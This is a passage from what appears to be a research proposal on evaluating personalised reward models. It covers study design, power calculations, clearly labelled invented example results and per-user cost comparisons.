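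The test needs 170 new people, each with 20 questions on topics that appear in neither the training data nor the ten shared pairs. Each person should supply their own questions, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

A policy model with no information about the user writes two answers to each question. Outside raters remove pairs in which one answer is less correct or less fluent than the other. The two answers in each remaining pair can still differ in length, detail and tone.

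Each person repeats five of the 20 choices at least three days later, which provides an estimate of the noise ceiling. For the blind ceiling, 20 other people judge a random sample of 200 pairs. Half of their votes determine which answer is more popular, and the other half measure how often people choose it. Using the same votes for both would bias the estimate upward.

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour for a half-hour task with about 15 comparisons, or about two minutes per comparison. At that rate, all the judgments in the experiment proposed here, including those for training, would cost roughly $23,000, excluding computing and platform fees.

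### What to measure

The first outcome is pairwise accuracy. To show how much of the available room a model uses, the researchers can convert its accuracy into a share:

share = (accuracy − blind ceiling) / (noise ceiling − blind ceiling)

If the ceilings are 68% and 84%, a model with an accuracy of 76% is halfway between them. The ceilings are estimates, so comparisons between models should rely on their accuracies rather than on their positions between the ceilings.

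The second outcome is whether people like the resulting answers. The policy model writes eight candidate answers to each of 20 further questions per person, and each reward model picks one through a knockout tournament, comparing two answers at a time. The same 170 people then compare the picks without knowing which model made them. In another condition, the policy model reads the person's history and writes an answer without a reward model.

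*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) is a small precedent. In it, 12 new users compared interfaces made with no user information, interfaces made with a written profile, and interfaces chosen from profile-based versions by two different methods.

Automatic ratings would be a poor substitute for users' own ratings. Hong and colleagues' reward model scored generic answers above personalised ones in 62.5% of comparisons without a profile of the user, but in 54.8% when it rated the same answers with one. Researchers also cannot assume that more personal answers are better. With ordinary instructions, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the answer that used their personal information 38.7% of the time and the one that did not 41.9% of the time.

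### How many pairs

Only the pairs on which two models disagree show which of them is better. Suppose they disagree on 20% of pairs, and model A is right on 11.5% of all pairs where B is wrong, while B is right on 8.5% where A is wrong. A then leads by 3 points. If d is the share of pairs on which they disagree and g is the gap to detect, the number of pairs needed is

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²))² / g²

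The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With d = 0.20 and g = 0.03,

n = (0.877 + 0.375)² / 0.0009 ≈ 1,740

This assumes the pairs are independent, but 20 pairs from one person are not. With a within-user correlation of 0.05, Miller's correction multiplies the number of pairs needed by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which brings it to about 3,400, or 20 from each of 170 people.

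A pilot study is needed to check both assumptions. If the models disagreed on 30% of pairs, the required sample size before correcting for correlation would rise from 1,740 to about 2,610. If the correlation were 0.1, correcting for it would raise the original 1,740 to about 5,050 instead of 3,400.

Existing tests are much too small to detect gaps of this size. Even if all the pairs were independent, the 334 pairs in the PersRM-R1 test could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 7 points, and Hong and colleagues' 800 pairs only gaps of at least about 4.4 points.

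Testing whether personal training helps a model use a history takes more data than a simple comparison. Researchers have to compare how much the history adds after personal training with how much it adds after general training. The difference between two independent gains has twice the variance of one, so 3,400 pairs could detect a difference of about 4.2 points, compared with 3 points for a single gain.

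### Three invented results

The numbers in the next three tables are invented. They give accuracy in per cent, averaged over the two kinds of output, with a blind ceiling of 68% and a noise ceiling of 84%. With 3,400 pairs and the assumptions above, the margin of error on a gap between two models is about 2 points.

**Invented result 1: specialised training is needed**

| Model | No history | Another user's | Own history |
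|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable pairs | 64 | 63 | 66 |
| General pairs | 67 | 66 | 69 |
| Personal pairs | 67 | 62 | 77 |
| Frontier model | 67 | 65 | 70 |

All the models have the same information in the last column, but only the one with personal training uses it much. That model leads the frontier model by 7 points. If the lead also held for larger base models, Li and colleagues would be right that capturing personal preferences takes specialised training. The 2-point gain in the first row would also support the conjecture in *PREFDISCO* that training on mathematics makes models inflexible, if checkable questions from other subjects did not have the same effect.

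**Invented result 2: only the user information was missing**

| Model | No history | Another user's | Own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable pairs | 66 | 63 | 76 |
| General pairs | 67 | 64 | 77 |
| Personal pairs | 67 | 63 | 77 |
| Frontier model | 67 | 64 | 78 |

Here every model gains 10 or 11 points when given the user's own history, and the kind of training makes almost no difference. Developers would then only have to give their existing reward models that history.

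**Invented result 3: the advantage vanishes as models grow**

| Model, with the user's own history | 8B | 30B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pairs | 69 | 74 | 78 |
| Personal pairs | 76 | 78 | 79 |
| Lead of personal training | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Training on personal preferences helps the small model a lot, but the 1-point lead it gives at 70 billion parameters is within the margin of error. This training would then be a way to save computing power, which was also the best interpretation of the PersRM-R1 results.

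The tables cannot show an effect of architecture because they average over scalar and generative outputs. If the premise about architecture is right, scalar models will perform worse than generative ones when both have the user's history, whatever pairs they were trained on.

### When to build a specialised model

The specialised model has to compete with the best general option that has the same history, whether that is a general reward model, a frontier model or a policy model that writes for the user directly. The decision then depends on the result:

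1. If the 95% interval for the specialised model's lead in accuracy lies above zero and people also prefer its answers, developers should build it, provided the improvement is worth the extra cost per user.
2. If the interval rules out a gap of more than 3 points in either direction and people show no clear preference, they should use the cheaper option.
3. If the general option is more accurate and people like its answers at least as well, they should use that.
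4. In any other case, they need more data.

The yearly cost per user is

cost = F / U + v × c

where F is the yearly cost of building and updating the model, U is the number of users, v is the number of verdicts per user, and c is the cost of one verdict. Suppose each person asks 1,000 questions a year. A knockout between eight candidates takes seven comparisons, each in two orders, so v is 14,000.

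As a hypothetical example, a specialised model might cost $60,000 a year to maintain plus $0.00005 per verdict, and a frontier model might cost $0.001 per verdict with no fixed cost. At 14,000 verdicts per user a year, the frontier model would cost $14 per user. The specialised model would cost $3.70 per user with 20,000 users and $30.70 with 2,000. The two would cost the same at about 4,500 users.

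With 2,000 users, the specialised model costs $16.70 more per person. If people preferred its answers on 3 more questions in every hundred, each person would get 30 better answers a year, at about 56 cents per better answer. Repeated scoring can also remove a small model's price advantage. *P-GenRM* uses 24 evaluations per answer in its most accurate setting. Using 24 per verdict here would raise the cost of the verdicts alone from $0.70 to $16.80 per user.
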